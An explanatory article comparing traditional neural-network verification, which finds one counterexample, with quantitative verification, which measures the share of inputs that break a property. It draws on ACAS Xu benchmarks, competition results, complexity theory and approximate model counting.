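# Quantitative and traditional verification of neural networks: counting violations versus finding one counterexample

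## What does a verifier tell you when it finds a counterexample?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish whether a system obeys a specification. In traditional verification, a program called a verifier returns either a proof that no input makes the network break a stated rule or a counterexample, which is one input that does. The verifier gives the same verdict for a network that breaks the rule on one input and a network that breaks it on nearly all inputs. Quantitative verification distinguishes these networks by measuring the share of inputs that break the rule.

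Engineers need both methods because they train a network on a finite set of examples, and the network must then handle inputs that nobody has tried. Testing more inputs helps, but a network that steers an aircraft or a car could pass many tests and still fail on an input between two of the tested points.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. It computes its output through layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, and in most of the networks discussed here it then applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy network with two inputs and one output. For the input (1, 0), the first layer computes the sums 5 and −1, the ReLUs turn these into 5 and 0, and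 the last layer outputs −5.

A property is a rule about such a function. It has an input condition, which defines the inputs the rule covers, and an output condition, which the network must meet on all of them. For the toy network, the rule might be that the output is at least 0 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input (1, 0) satisfies the input condition, but its output is −5, so (1, 0) is a counterexample. For a network N, an input condition P and an output condition Q, a counterexample is any input x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false.

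Many of the properties researchers check concern local robustness, which *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines for a single reference input. The input condition covers every input within a distance δ of the reference, and the output condition is that they all get the same label. For an image classifier, this means that changes too small for a person to notice must not change the label.

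The standard example in the field is a different kind of rule, written for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of "clear of conflict" (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system picks the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies.

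*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks. The most relevant here is φ2, which covers encounters where the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The two angles may take any value. In every such encounter, "clear of conflict", the advice to carry on, must not receive the highest score, which would rank it worst of the five options. This requirement is modest, because a network that advises turning away from a slow, distant intruder still satisfies φ2 if it ranks some other option below carrying on.

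### SAT, UNSAT and unknown

A verifier searches for an input that satisfies the input condition and breaks the output condition. SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that such an input exists, so the property fails, and the tool normally supplies the input. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds for every input that satisfies the input condition. "Unknown" means that the tool stopped without an answer or ran out of time.

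A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, explains that incomplete verifiers are typically sound, so a user can rely on their proofs but must accept more undecided results. Completeness matters less in practice than in theory because time is limited. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a trial of 60,000 robustness properties on six image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds for each property, the strongest verifier left 2,994 undecided overall and 14% undecided on one of the networks.

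A SAT answer is also easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer depends on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have bugs. Even a correct algorithm can lose its guarantee when it is implemented. Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete, but warned that their program does not guarantee soundness because its floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers.

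The competition organisers deal with this by running every submitted counterexample through the network themselves. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. In 2026 the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, while the winner received one. Proofs are harder to check. On a benchmark of two small vision transformers, a tool named ACT returned UNSAT for all 200 queries, while the overall winner did so for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools, so we can't tell from the score alone whether all 200 proofs are valid. Ladner and colleagues list, as a longer-term goal, requiring every UNSAT answer to come with a proof that others can check.

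### How the search works

ReLUs make verification difficult. Each one is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once every ReLU is fixed in one state, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. The general problem is NP-complete, which is covered in the section on counting.

Reluplex, the 2017 program that made these networks a benchmark, extended the simplex method, an algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It let the ReLU constraints be temporarily unsatisfied, repaired them one at a time, and split the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. This avoided most of the combinations, but Reluplex was still slow. It took about four and a half days of computing to prove that 41 networks satisfied property φ1, which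 concerns the same distant, slow intruder, and it timed out on the other four.

Most current verifiers use branch and bound. The tool first computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce over the input region. This range is quick to compute because it is loose, so it usually includes outputs the network never produces. If even the worst value in the range satisfies the rule, the rule is proved for the region. If not, the tool runs the network on an input suspected of breaking the rule. If the input does break it, the tool has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem, either by dividing the input region or by fixing one ReLU as active or inactive, and computes tighter ranges for the pieces.

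*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small case. A positive number means the verifier has proved a piece, and a negative number measures how badly the loose range breaks the rule.

1. The whole problem scores −2.1. The suspicious input turns out to be harmless, so the tool splits the problem in two.
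2. Both halves score below zero, again with false alarms, and the tool splits each of them.
3. Of the four quarters, two score 0.4 and are proved. One scores −0.3 with another false alarm. The last scores −1.4, and this time the input really does break the rule.

The tool stops there and returns SAT. It doesn't explore the last quarter any further or go back to the quarter that scored −0.3, which might contain no violations or many. This is sensible for a yes-or-no question, since more work could not change the answer. Zhang and colleagues speed up the search by visiting the most suspicious pieces first, which finds a counterexample sooner and leaves more of the input region unexamined.

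False alarms occur on φ2 itself. In *Reluplex*'s labeling, N3,3 is the network for a previous advice of "weak right" and five seconds to loss of separation. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports an exact and an approximate analysis of whether N3,3 obeys φ2. The exact analysis found that it does, after almost seven hours, but the approximate analysis took about fifteen minutes and failed to confirm it.

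The verifier α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The best of these verifiers run branch and bound on graphics processors. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the queries on which Reluplex had timed out. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on networks of different sizes.

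| Networks | Parameters | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 (139 hold, 47 fail) |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a query is. Some of the VGGNet16 queries let only one pixel vary, which leaves little to search, while the transformer benchmark contains only queries that a quick bound could not settle. The ranking of verifiers also needs care, because a user with one hard query may do better with the third-place tool. König ran eight complete verifiers from earlier years on 79 image classifiers and found that the best ones complemented each other, with some solving queries that others could not.

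### What one counterexample is good for

A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim. If a manufacturer states that a network never advises a strong turn in some situation, one input on which it does so proves the claim false, no matter how many other inputs give good results.

A counterexample also helps with debugging. Another ACAS Xu property, φ8, concerns a network whose previous advice was "weak left". When the vertical separation is large, this network should either repeat that advice or report clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input on which it did neither. The input confirmed that the network disagreed with the original lookup table, as simulations had already shown, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address the disagreement. Other researchers have automated the step from counterexample to correction. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided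 Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this kind of repair to every network that violates φ2, which gives 34 cases, and compares each repaired network with the original on more than 24 million inputs to see what else has changed.

Marzari and colleagues write that φ2 fails on 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, a figure that recurs in this literature, and they use it as their main argument for counting violations. The denominator is slightly misleading because Katz and colleagues wrote φ2 for only 36 of the networks, leaving out the nine whose previous advice was clear of conflict. In their own run, 35 of the 36 failed. The 2026 competition checked all 45, and its results appear to show five more failures among the other nine, which would make 39. On any of these counts, φ2 fails on most of the networks.

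For each of the 34 networks, a verifier returns SAT and one input that violates the property. These identical verdicts don't help an engineer decide which network to repair first or whether a new round of training has made things better. Marzari and colleagues note that the verdicts don't show how many such inputs exist or how likely the system is to meet one in use. The counterexamples don't show this either, because each is just the first violation the search found and may not be typical of the others or the worst of them.

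Marzari and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they call it impossible to choose between two failing models with a SAT/UNSAT verifier, because one can run the verifier repeatedly with different settings. Katz and colleagues did this for local robustness by varying δ around a fixed input, and for one input they found that the largest safe distance was between 0.025 and 0.05. Two networks that both fail at 0.1 may well have different largest safe distances. But this distance only measures how close the nearest violation is, and a network with a violation close to the input can still have very few violations.

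Whether a violation matters is a judgement about the rule, which neither finding a counterexample nor counting the violations exactly can settle. Katz and colleagues reported that the φ2 failures they found were acceptable behaviour. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may go on advising one even when the intruder is far away.

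When the verifier returns UNSAT, the violation rate, which is the share of allowed inputs that break the property, is zero. N3,3 satisfies φ2, for example, and sampling or counting could add nothing to that proof. Traditional and quantitative verification give different information only where a property fails, as on the 34 networks, or where no verifier can decide it in the time available. α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries undecided, and for those a bound on the violation rate may be the most that anyone can get.

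## What does it mean to measure the share of inputs that break a property?

The violation rate is the measure of the inputs that break the property divided by the measure of all the inputs that the property covers. The choice of measure depends on whether the inputs form a finite set or a continuous region.

### Counts, volumes and distributions

For a finite set with equal weights, measuring means counting:

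violation rate = (number of counterexamples) / (number of inputs that satisfy the input condition)

Marzari and colleagues apply this formula to their toy network, whose output should be at least 0 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. They round each input to two decimal places, which leaves 101 values per input and 10,201 pairs. The output is negative for 8,951 of these pairs, including the counterexample (1, 0), so the violation rate is 87.7%.

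Without the rounding, the square contains infinitely many points and infinitely many of them break the rule, so dividing one count by the other makes no sense. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use an integral instead:

violation rate = ∫ 1[x breaks the property] · p(x) dx

The bracketed term equals 1 if x is a counterexample and 0 otherwise. The function p is a probability density over the inputs that the property covers. If p is uniform, the integral is the violating volume divided by the total volume. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio and requires the input region to have a volume above zero. A rule that fixes one input at an exact value, such as a single speed, covers a flat slice of the input space. The slice has no volume in the full space, so the share has to be measured within the slice.

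Marzari and colleagues treat inputs as discrete because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. This works well for an evenly spaced grid, such as all numbers with two decimal places. Floating-point numbers, however, are denser near zero, and fewer than 1% of the single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 lie in the upper half of that range. If each one counted equally, the violation rate would therefore mostly reflect very small inputs.

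A violation rate always depends on an input distribution, even if none is stated. Baluta, Shen and colleagues point out in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019) that dividing the number of violations by the number of possible inputs implicitly assumes a uniform distribution. Li, Chen and colleagues use a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) because engineers often model sensor noise that way. Webb and colleagues suggest that the density could also give more weight to more damaging violations, although the result would then no longer be the frequency of failures. A later section covers how to choose the distribution.

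### An example with three input bits

Baluta and colleagues illustrate counting with a binarized neural network, whose weights and activations take only two values. It has three input bits and one output bit, which makes it small enough to check by hand. They use it to study a trojan attack, in which an attacker tampers with a network so that inputs containing a chosen trigger get the label the attacker wants. Here the trigger is x₃ = 1 and the attacker wants the output 0, so the property to check is that every input with x₃ = 1 gives the output 1.

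The original network f outputs 1 when x₃ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. The tampered network f₂ outputs 1 only when x₁ and x₃ are both 1. Four inputs have x₃ = 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Output of f | Output of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original network breaks the property on 1 of the 4 inputs, a rate of 25%, and the tampered network breaks it on 2, a rate of 50%. A traditional verifier returns SAT for both, and it could return the same counterexample, (0, 0, 1), each time. Baluta and colleagues also describe another tampered network, f₁, in which the attacker has set the weights into three of the five internal nodes to zero. It computes exactly the same function as f, so its rate is still 25%.

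Baluta and colleagues turn a count into a probability by dividing by all 2³ = 8 possible inputs, which gives 1/8 for f and 2/8 for f₂. These are the probabilities that a random input both carries the trigger and gives the output 0. Dividing by only the four inputs that carry the trigger gives 1/4 and 2/4, the probabilities of the output 0 among those inputs. Both kinds of figure are sensible to report, but they can't be compared with each other because their denominators differ.

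The distribution can even change which of two networks has the higher rate. Another network, g, breaks the property only on (1, 1, 1). With uniform weights, its rate is 25%, half that of f₂. But if x₁ and x₂ are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.9, the rate of g rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, while the rate of f₂, which fails whenever x₁ is 0, drops to 10%. The rate of f can never exceed that of f₂, because f₂ fails on every input where f fails. A ranking holds under every distribution only when one network's violations include all of the other's.

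### Why a counterexample may come as no surprise

Webb and colleagues, like Baluta and colleagues, argue that people should expect a SAT answer for many trained networks. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. They write that nobody is likely to train such a network so well that it never makes a mistake, and that a network that good would probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, and an expected SAT answer doesn't help with that decision. Since most applications tolerate some risk, Webb and colleagues propose showing that the probability of a violation is below a threshold, rather than exactly zero.

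Baluta and colleagues point out that training a network involves chance, and that designers usually claim a network behaves well with high probability, not always. One counterexample doesn't contradict such a claim, but a large number would. They apply the same reasoning to adversarial examples, inputs that a network labels differently after a small change. They cite research in which such inputs are a normal consequence of the errors that any statistical classifier makes. If so, the useful question is whether a network has many of them. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, adds that it is often unclear how designers intended a trained network to behave, whereas people can formally specify and check for security violations in traditional software.

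This argument is convincing for large classifiers and demanding rules, but less so for small controllers and modest rules. Most of the ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition hold for every input, so a failure there is worth knowing about. The argument also doesn't show that a low violation rate is good enough, since an attacker can search for the rare inputs that fail.

### What each answer implies

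Traditional and quantitative verification constrain each other's answers, more tightly for finite input sets than for continuous ones. In the table below, every input in the finite set has a positive weight, and inputs in the continuous region are uniformly distributed.

| What is known | Finite input set | Continuous region |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | The rate is zero | The rate is zero |
| SAT | The rate is at least the weight of one input | The rate may be anything from 0 to 100% |
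| The rate is above zero | A counterexample exists | A counterexample exists |
| The rate is exactly zero | No counterexample exists | A counterexample may still exist |

A small network illustrates the last row, which is surprising. It has one input x and outputs ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), the distance between x and 0.5. The property requires the output to be greater than 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and only x = 0.5 breaks it. A complete verifier returns SAT, but the violation rate is zero because a single point has zero length. Webb and colleagues equate a zero integral with a formally verified network, which is slightly too strong because of cases like this. Zhang and colleagues state only the implication that always holds, that a property true of every input is true of 100% of the volume.

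In this example the network only just breaks the rule, since any output above 0 would have satisfied it. A counterexample that breaks a rule by a clear margin has other counterexamples around it, because the output can't change abruptly. Moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d, where L is a number called the Lipschitz constant. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, assume that the network has such a constant, as many common architectures do.

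Suppose the rule is that the output must be at least 0, and the output for some input x is −m. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, an input at distance d from x has an output of at most −m + L × d, which is negative if d is less than m/L. Every allowed input within a radius of m/L therefore breaks the rule too. With m = 0.1 and L = 10, the radius is 0.01.

That neighbourhood has a positive volume, but the volume is tiny. Take a network with five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and measure distance by the largest change in any one input. The neighbourhood is then a box with sides of 0.02, and its volume is

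0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹

or about one input in 312 million. With ordinary straight-line distance the neighbourhood is a ball, whose volume is only 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both figures assume that the counterexample lies at least 0.01 from the edge of the region. If it lies in a corner, only 1/32 of the box is inside. The guarantee also shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. For a small greyscale image of 784 pixels, the same box would take up about 10⁻¹³³² of the input space.

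The true rate may be far higher, since this calculation uses only one known counterexample. A SAT answer therefore gives almost no information about the rate, even when the margin and Lipschitz constant are known. Conversely, a proof that the rate is below 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ would rule out every counterexample that has a margin of 0.1 or more and lies at least 0.01 from the edge, but current bounds are far too imprecise for such a proof. On nine ACAS Xu networks, Li and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

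### Four different requests

Someone who asks "how often" a network breaks a property may want any of four things. The table shows each one for the tampered network f₂, with uniform weights.

| Request | Example of an answer for f₂ | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rate | 50% | Ranking models |
| Bounds on the rate | Between 25% and 75% | Ranking models when the exact rate is out of reach |
| A test against a threshold | No, the rate is not below 30% | Enforcing an acceptable failure rate |
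| A list of the violations | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Blocking unsafe actions, retraining |

An engineer can rank any number of models by their exact violation rates. Marzari and colleagues also suggest tracking the violation count during training and trying to minimise it. Bounds on the rates are often enough for ranking. Li and colleagues put the violation rate of the ACAS Xu network 1-6 between 0 and 1.5%, and that of network 3-1 between 2.8% and 7.7%. These ranges don't overlap, so network 1-6 has the lower violation rate under their input distribution. The range for network 2-2, 0.8% to 7.6%, overlaps with that for network 3-1, so those two can't be ranked without tighter bounds.

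These bounds also show that two of the three networks have counterexamples, which is the traditional question, because the lower bounds for 3-1 and 2-2 are above zero. The lower bound for 1-6 is zero to six decimal places, so it doesn't show whether that network has one. The figures should not be taken as violation rates for φ2 as Katz and colleagues wrote it, because Li and colleagues name the same property but describe a network as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, while the original rule forbids it from having the highest.

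Boetius and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds that hold with certainty, and contrast them with confidence intervals, which hold only with a chosen probability. They recommend the certain bounds for high-risk applications. Confidence intervals usually take less computation, and may be enough for ranking two prototypes in a laboratory.

A regulator or manufacturer may not care whether the violation rate is 0.2% or 0.3%, as long as it is below 1%. Baluta mentions proposals for road safety standards that would set a sufficiently low failure rate for the perception systems of self-driving cars, and engineers could then check each product against it. Zhang and colleagues include the threshold in the property. In their example, a network assigns cars to one of four parking lots, and the property requires it to choose the first lot for at least 90% of the positions in that lot, which is equivalent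 to a violation rate of at most 10%.

An acceptable threshold for the violation rate depends on how many inputs the network will process. If a car's network processes 30 camera images a second and has a violation rate of one in a million, it will fail about once every nine hours on average, provided the images follow the chosen distribution. That may be unacceptable over the life of the car, even if the rate seems negligible for a single image.

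Rough bounds can settle a threshold test if the true rate is far from the threshold, but a rate close to the threshold causes trouble. Boetius and colleagues note that when the two are exactly equal, a tool may keep tightening its bounds forever without reaching a verdict. They exclude this case from their proof of completeness and suggest moving the threshold by a tiny amount. Baluta instead allows for a gap. The user chooses a threshold θ, a gap η and an error probability δ, and the test must then meet two conditions:

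- If the rate is at most θ, the test answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the rate is above θ + η, the test answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

Either answer is acceptable when the violation rate is between θ and θ + η. If θ is 1% and η is 0.1 percentage points, a network with a rate of 1.05% could pass or fail. A manufacturer who can't accept a rate above 1% should therefore set θ at 0.9%.

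A rate doesn't show where the violations are. Two networks with the same rate may need different repairs if one fails throughout a single compact region and the other fails in hundreds of scattered patches. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore treat listing the safe or unsafe regions as a separate problem in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. Adding up the volumes of the regions in a complete list also gives the rate. To keep the list short, they look for boxes whose sides are no shorter than a chosen length.

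One use for such a list is to build a shield, a program that overrides the network on inputs where it would act unsafely. If the shield overrides the network only in listed unsafe regions, any unsafe region missing from the list lets a violation through. If it instead overrides the network everywhere except in listed safe regions, a missing region only causes unnecessary overrides. Marzari and colleagues concentrate on safe regions, but their guarantee is statistical. With a chosen confidence, at least a chosen share of a region they call safe is safe, so a shield built on their list could still let a few violations through.

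Retraining doesn't need a complete list of violations, or even whole regions of them, because every genuine violation is a useful training example. Webb and colleagues' sampling method produces violating inputs as a by-product of estimating the violation rate. The method aims to draw them from the whole set of violations in proportion to their probability, so they should be more representative than the single counterexample at which a verifier stops.

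## Why is counting harder than finding one, and how do logic-based tools count?

A program looking for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds, but one counting violations has to account for every input the property covers. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes this difference precise. Its standard examples are Boolean formulas, whose variables are either true or false.

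### NP and #P

Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, use a formula with two variables:

(p or not q) and (q or not p)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when both clauses are true.

| p | q | p or not q | q or not p | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | false | true | false |
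| false | false | true | true | **true** |

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes the formula true. Here the answer is yes, and a program can tell after reading the first row. Model counting is the problem of finding how many assignments make the formula true. Here the answer is 2, and a program that goes row by row has to read the whole table to find it. The table for a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ rows, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

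The satisfiability problem belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a satisfying assignment, which is easy to check even if finding it took a long search. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in NP. A fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

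The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist when each solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. It is #P-complete if it is also in #P, as model counting is.

A count also answers the yes-or-no question, because a formula has a solution whenever the count is above zero. A yes-or-no answer doesn't give the count, and counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Formulas that never use "not", such as (p or q) and (q or r), are an example. Setting every variable to true always satisfies such a formula, so finding a solution takes no search. Counting the solutions takes more work. If q is true, p and r can take any values, which gives four solutions. If q is false, both p and r must be true, which gives a fifth. Zhang and colleagues note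 that counting is intractable in general even for formulas of this kind.

A theorem that Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 suggests how much harder counting may be than finding one counterexample. It shows that a fast program could solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy with one call to a #P solver. This hierarchy contains NP and also questions that alternate "there is" with "for every", such as whether there is a controller setting that is safe for every input.

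### Finding a violation is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021 (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*).

Showing that the problem belongs to NP requires a short proof for every SAT answer. Alsmann and colleagues outline a proof that gives the state of each ReLU in one bit, which takes 300 bits for an ACAS Xu network. The counterexample itself might not be short, because its inputs are real numbers and might have endless decimals. Fixing the ReLU states makes the network linear, so a linear program (a standard and fast kind of optimisation problem) can determine whether any allowed input produces exactly those states and breaks the property.

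Real hardware rounds numbers, so a network has only finitely many possible inputs. Alsmann and colleagues prove that finding a violation is still NP-complete for networks that use fixed-precision arithmetic throughout.

### Matching solutions one to one

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is as hard as anything in NP. It does this by translating Boolean formulas into networks, so that a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for formulas. Marzari and colleagues use the same translation for counting. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The translation then needs three pieces:

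- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with parts a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 if at least one part is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0.
- The network's output is the sum of the clause values, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

For the formula with p and q, the clause values simplify to 1 − ReLU(q − p) and 1 − ReLU(p − q). Their sum is 2 when p and q are equal and 1 when they differ. If the property requires the output to stay below 2, the violations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are the two solutions of the formula.

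To answer a yes-or-no question, the network only needs to have some violation whenever the formula has some solution. With such a loose translation, though, one formula with two solutions might become a network with a thousand violations, and another formula with two solutions might become a network with only one, so nobody could recover the number of solutions from the number of violations. When every solution corresponds to exactly one violation, the two counts are equal, and any fast method for counting violations would also quickly count the solutions of any formula. Complexity theorists call this one-to-one translation parsimonious. Marzari and colleagues point out that the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete, so the one-to-one match has to be shown.

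Baluta and colleagues used this argument in 2019 to prove that counting violations is #P-hard for binarized networks. In their version, one node for each clause outputs 1 if any part of the clause is true, and a final node outputs 1 if all the clause nodes do. Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that counting is #P-complete for ReLU networks whose inputs lie on a finite grid.

The inputs must be restricted to a grid. If p and q could take any value between 0 and 1, the small network above would output 2 whenever p = q, so a formula with two solutions would give infinitely many violations. Marzari and colleagues assume inputs of 0 and 1 for simplicity and write that a finer grid would also work. But with steps of 0.01, this network has 101 violations, so a finer grid needs an extra condition that keeps each input at 0 or 1.

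These worst-case theorems imply that no method counts quickly on every network, unless fast methods exist for all of #P, but a particular network may still be easy. In practice, counting is also much slower than finding one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds to find a counterexample to φ2 on the ACAS Xu network 2-7, while their exact counter had not finished after 24 hours. The counter relied on an older verifier, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

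### Hardness in very narrow networks

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) makes it unlikely that counting becomes easy for networks with a simple enough shape. The paper covers networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and any number of layers, but only a few nodes in each layer. The number of nodes in a layer is the network's width.

They encode a whole assignment in the one input as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For the formula with p and q, the four assignments become 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The network extracts the digits one at a time, checks the clauses and outputs 0 if all of them are true. In this example it outputs 0 at 5/16 and 15/16, the codes for the formula's two solutions, and a positive number at the other two points. Skipping the digits 0 and 2 leaves gaps between the codes, which a ReLU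 network needs because its output can't jump from one digit's value to the next.

Bournez and colleagues prove that counting the zeros among these encoded inputs is #P-complete for networks of width 3. Testing the count against a threshold isn't much easier. Deciding whether more than half of the encoded inputs are zeros is complete for PP, the class of problems of deciding whether most candidates are solutions. In general, a program that could test a count against any threshold could also find the exact count, because about n tests narrow 2ⁿ possibilities down to one.

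The result has two limits. Finding a violation is easy at width 1, and the counting theorem covers only the encoded points, not all real numbers between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues extended the yes-or-no result to all real inputs using one more node per layer, but they leave the same extension for counting as an open problem.

### Approximate counting with parity constraints

An estimate within a factor of two of the true count would be enough for many purposes, but even this is hard to get in general. Such an estimate must be zero when the true count is zero and positive otherwise, so it reveals whether any solution exists, which is the NP-complete question. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time method can guarantee this accuracy on all networks, even with random sampling, unless NP equals RP, a class of problems that randomised programs solve quickly. Few researchers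 expect the two to be equal.

Larry Stockmeyer showed that a program can get around this by estimating the count, with guaranteed accuracy, if it can call a solver for NP problems. This took too much computation to be practical until researchers built SAT solvers, which find solutions of Boolean formulas and are often fast on real formulas despite being slow in the worst case.

1. Draw a random parity constraint. Toss a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, then toss once more to decide whether the number of true variables among those included must be even or odd. On average, half of the solutions meet the constraint.
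2. Draw more constraints in the same way. With k of them, the solutions fall into 2ᵏ buckets, and only the solutions in one bucket meet all k constraints.
3. List the solutions in that bucket. The SAT solver finds one, the program adds a clause that forbids it, and the solver looks for another until none are left.
4. If the list grows too long, add constraints. If the bucket holds too few solutions, remove some.
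5. Multiply the number of solutions found by 2ᵏ.
6. Repeat the procedure with fresh constraints and take the median of the estimates.

Suppose a formula has 1,000 solutions. Four constraints make 16 buckets with an average of 62.5 solutions each. If the solver finds 60 in the chosen bucket, the estimate is 60 × 16 = 960. This takes 61 solver runs, including one to confirm that no solutions are left in the bucket, while listing every solution to the formula would take 1,001. The reduction in runs grows with the number of solutions. For 10¹⁸ solutions, 54 constraints leave an average of about 56 in each bucket, so the solver has no more to list than before.

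Fixing the values of four variables would also divide the assignments into 16 parts, but the violations could be spread very unevenly among them. If every violation of a network has its first input bit set to 1, fixing that bit at 0 leaves nothing to count, and the estimate is zero. A random parity constraint depends on many variables, so it is unlikely to match a pattern in the violations.

But a single constraint halves the solutions only on average. The formula with p and q has the solutions (true, true) and (false, false). A constraint that includes only p keeps one of them. A constraint that includes both variables keeps both solutions if it requires an even number of true variables, and neither if it requires an odd number. The program therefore needs several repetitions and buckets that hold dozens of solutions.

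### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Baluta and colleagues define the accuracy of an approximate count with two numbers that the user chooses, a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. If C is the true count and r the estimate, the method promises that

Pr[ C/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) × C ] ≥ 1 − δ

The error is multiplicative, so it scales with the count. The default values are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. With 1,000 true solutions, the estimate lies between 556 and 1,800 with at least 80% probability.

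The example with 16 buckets shows where such a promise comes from. Each solution lands in the chosen bucket with probability 1/16, and the random constraints make any two solutions land there independently of each other. The variance of the number in the bucket is therefore

1,000 × (1/16) × (15/16) ≈ 58.6

which gives a standard deviation of about 7.7. An estimate between 556 and 1,800 requires between 34.7 and 112.5 solutions in the bucket, so a failure means missing the average of 62.5 by at least 27.8. Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a random quantity strays far from its average, puts the probability of that at no more than 58.6 / 27.8² ≈ 7.6%. Taking the median of several runs lowers it further. A practical counter has to choose the number of constraints as it goes, because it doesn't know the true count in advance, and this makes the full proof longer.

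A multiplicative guarantee suits rare violations. If 1,000 out of 2⁶⁶ inputs break a property, the estimate must be within a factor of 1.8 of 1,000. A random sample of any realistic size would contain no violations, giving an estimate of zero. That estimate would satisfy an additive guarantee, which only bounds the difference between the estimated and true rates.

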